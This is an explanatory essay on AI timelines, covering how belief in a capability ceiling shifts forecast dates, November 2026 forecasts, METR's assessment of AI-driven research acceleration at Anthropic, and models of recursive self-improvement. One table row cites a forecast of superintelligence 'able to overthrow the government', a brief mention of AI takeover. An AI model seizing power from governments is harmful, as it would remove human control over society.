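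People often call the length of the second interval "takeoff speed". Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that even people who don't worry much about AI now often expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects they worry less mainly because they expect a long wait between AGI and AI that transforms the world.

### Where each limit enters

An efficiency limit close to human level would lengthen the second interval but not the first, because AI could still match people before reaching the limit. A task limit would do the same for the tasks it applied to, such as noughts and crosses, so a forecaster who defines superintelligence as being better than people at "virtually all" tasks must be excluding them. If much of business and politics turned out to be as unpredictable as a coin toss, AI could far surpass everyone at mathematics and still not meet that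 definition.

The training limit could lengthen either interval. AI might stall before it matched the best experts in fields where nobody can check answers reliably, or it might match them and then stop improving until somebody found a new way to train it. Either would delay superhuman reasoning without ruling it out. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that AI will need a new training method, and expects finding one to take ten years, should add ten years to the date in 30% of cases rather than change it to "never" in those cases.

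### What a 30% chance of a ceiling does to a median date

Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability *c* to a ceiling that would stop AI from ever becoming clearly superior. If *F*(*t*) is the chance they would give to superiority by date *t* without a ceiling, then

P(superior by *t*) = (1 − *c*) × *F*(*t*)

If *c* is 30%, this probability reaches 50% only when *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The forecaster's median date therefore moves from the 50th to the 71st percentile of the dates they would expect without a ceiling.

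| Chance of a ceiling | Where the median falls among the dates expected without one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50th percentile |
| 10% | 56th percentile |
| 30% | 71st percentile |
| 45% | 91st percentile |
| Over 50% | No median date |

A possible ceiling adds more years to a forecaster's median if the forecaster was already more uncertain about the timing. Suppose two people, assuming there is no ceiling, both give a median of five years until AI reasoning becomes superhuman. On the same assumption, one is 90% sure it will take less than eight years, and the other is 90% sure it will take less than twenty. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, a 30% chance of a ceiling moves the first person's median to about six years and the second person's to about nine.

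Believing there may be a ceiling only shrinks near-term probabilities in proportion. For someone who sees a 30% chance of a ceiling, a 50% chance of superhuman reasoning by 2029 becomes 35%, and a 10% chance becomes 7%. Getting from 50% down to 5% would require being 90% sure of a ceiling, so a moderate belief in one is not a good reason to dismiss early dates.

### The forecasts of November 2026

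Several forecasters revised their dates in November 2026, mainly because METR had just reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at nearly all tasks.

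The group's dates had already been getting earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of software engineering at an AI company had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the dates moved only slightly, and Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November 10, everyone in the group thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

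The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind too. Earlier, in an interview on the Limitless Podcast, he had suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Others are less confident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project is slightly too confident about 2027, though he writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR had arrived by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, which he discussed with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The table also includes a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano,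 from Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
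| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's and Christiano's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Belief in a ceiling should hardly change the expected date of a SAR. A company might prefer AI researchers to the best human team because they were fast, cheap and numerous, even if none was better than a good human. The belief should change forecasts of TED-AI much more, since TED-AI has to be better than the experts. Patel's forecast for 2030 only requires AI to equal them.

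Small differences in wording can also change the dates people give. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the dates should have been close together. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

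### How the AI Futures Project got 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
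| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last date becomes later if the model also has to match a smaller speed-up in May. The methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If those sources were misleading, several of the dates would be wrong together.

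The group now infers from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave that less than a 4% chance. Either the model was wrong or the new estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mainly looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters often measure AI progress by effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, defines the gain between two models as the extra computing power developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier algorithms. Doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency gives a fourfold gain.

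AI can help researchers find better algorithms, and those produce better AI, which can help with the next round of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress:

1. Suppose that computing power and better algorithms each used to account for half of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
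2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of labour × computing power. Tripling the speed with the same computing power takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that AI must be speeding researchers up about tenfold.

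Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. But the calculation assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the evidence for that is uncertain.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

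The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

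If the true overall figure is 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.24. That would fit the expectations of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The case for much earlier dates therefore depends on the acceleration being near METR's central estimate.

There are several reasons to doubt a lasting acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, perhaps because the index had understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models.

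METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside group with access to internal data is still a better source than a company's announcement, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

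Anthropic's position was close to METR's. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup was plausibly higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

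METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. Its figure for all developers together was lower, as we would expect if some had sped up much more than others. The evidence is therefore stronger for a substantial speed-up at one leading company than for a general one.

### When does the feedback run away?

A 1.7-fold speed-up is not in itself an explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms, faster and faster, without more chips or much new data from the world. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this process would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before stopping.

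In a simple model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. By Cotra's square-root rule, twice as many researchers with the same computing power work only 1.41 times as fast. Each doubling also takes *k* times as much work as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. Each doubling therefore takes *k*/1.41 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *k* is less than 1.41.

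If *k* is 1.2, each doubling takes 85% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years and four months. In practice something would stop them, such as a limit on how efficient algorithms can be. If *k* is 1.6, each doubling takes 13% longer than the last, so the feedback fades. A modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find therefore determines whether progress explodes or gradually slows.

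In this model, AI researchers only become more numerous. Without a ceiling near human level, they could also become better at choosing experiments, which would strengthen the feedback. Otherwise, the company would have to rely on numbers and speed alone. Someone who believes in a ceiling should therefore think an intelligence explosion is less likely, and expect it to produce less if it happens.

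*AI 2027*'s forecasts of the second interval show how sensitive these dates are to the assumed speed-up. Lunt notes in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that *AI 2027* estimates human researchers would need 19 years to get from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, and that SARs would speed up the work 25-fold. Together, those estimates give about nine months, or less if the speed-up keeps growing. With a speed-up of 2.5, the wait would be more than seven years. Lunt complains that only intuition supports the choice between such numbers. METR's evidence now helps to estimate the speed-up AI provides today, but not the speed-up future SARs would provide.

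### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel's main argument for early dates comes from mathematics. AI solved famous problems by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

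The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a method improves its models, which it can find out by running the method.

This is a good reply, but testing a training method is much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. An idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and the people who choose which ideas to test on large models still need good judgement. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

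Anthropic and OpenAI are rapidly increasing their use of AI in their own research. Patel reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of users went from about $1,000 of AI coding help a day to over $7,000 during the summer. AI is doing more of the work, but these figures don't measure how much progress results from it.

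### Reasons for scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He accepts that AI will probably help build better AI and become more capable than people, but doubts that this will transform the world within a few years. One of his reasons is that dramatic changes are rare, so forecasts of the fastest transformation in history need unusually strong evidence.

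Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive and thinks they show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect. A low starting probability is reasonable, but it should rise as evidence comes in. We also can't infer from it whether people are near a ceiling, because superhuman reasoning could arrive gradually.

Another reason for scepticism is that benchmarks may exaggerate how close AI is to matching experts at ordinary work. Ramez Naam's comparison of METR-style time horizons with AI companies' internal data suggests a very large gap, which would make the first interval longer than test scores imply. Patel (2026) partly agrees, saying in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. But he expects automated AI research to produce better learners,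 whereas a sceptic might think that AI needs to learn better before it can automate the research.

Lunt has a more fundamental objection, a version of the training limit. Lunt thinks language models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking that produces new connections. In Lunt's view, a network that passes information through a fixed number of layers, writes one word and then starts again can't explore many ideas at once. Lunt therefore expected language models to plateau until developers switched to a different design. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because AI found connections that specialists had missed for decades.

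### How past forecasts turned out

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Williams cites this as one of several cases in which people who expected fast progress did better than their critics, though events with a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI up to 2026 also held up surprisingly well.

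Extending trends has also given dates that were too late. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at the MIT research centre CBMM, extended METR's seven-month doubling time and predicted that in early 2027 AI would do a full day's intellectual work with 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's software tasks in February 2026, about a year earlier than predicted. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was also too low, even though it allowed for the faster recent trend.

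But some people have expected too much. Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

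The predictions in *AI 2027* have a mixed record. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By November, their group thought AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings concern different quantities, so both could be right.

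Lunt predicted that AI would not produce important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident. The proofs of 2026 refute that prediction a year before its deadline. Some of Lunt's other predictions could still come true, including that AI research won't be fully automated by the end of 2027.

Most of these forecasts are about AI reaching a human standard, so they concern the first interval. Top forecasters also gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, which is more relevant to the second interval because no person had solved any of the remaining problems. AI's success is a reason to doubt that the second interval will be long in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about fields where answers are harder to check.

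### Which disagreements are about a ceiling?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about speed. If Kokotajlo's probability of AI better than any expert before 2029 were 50%, a ceiling would have to be 60% likely to lower it to Erdil's 20%. Erdil doesn't argue that a ceiling is nearly that likely. Erdil doubts that software can improve itself quickly with a fixed supply of chips, but still thinks full automation is more likely than not by 2040. Cheaper chips and new data could make it possible even if software self-improvement stalled.

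Williams's doubts are also mostly about speed, but Williams suggests that superintelligence may be less powerful than enthusiasts expect, which is compatible with a limit. Naam's evidence is about how far AI is from matching people. Lunt predicts a plateau that a new design could end. Of the views examined here, only Chollet's efficiency limit and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting world events imply that people are already near the best possible performance.

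A SAR arriving in 2027 wouldn't refute Chollet's claim if the AI researchers succeeded through speed and numbers without learning more from each experiment than people do. If no SAR arrived until 2040, that would support Erdil's view of the feedback but wouldn't show that a ceiling caused the delay.
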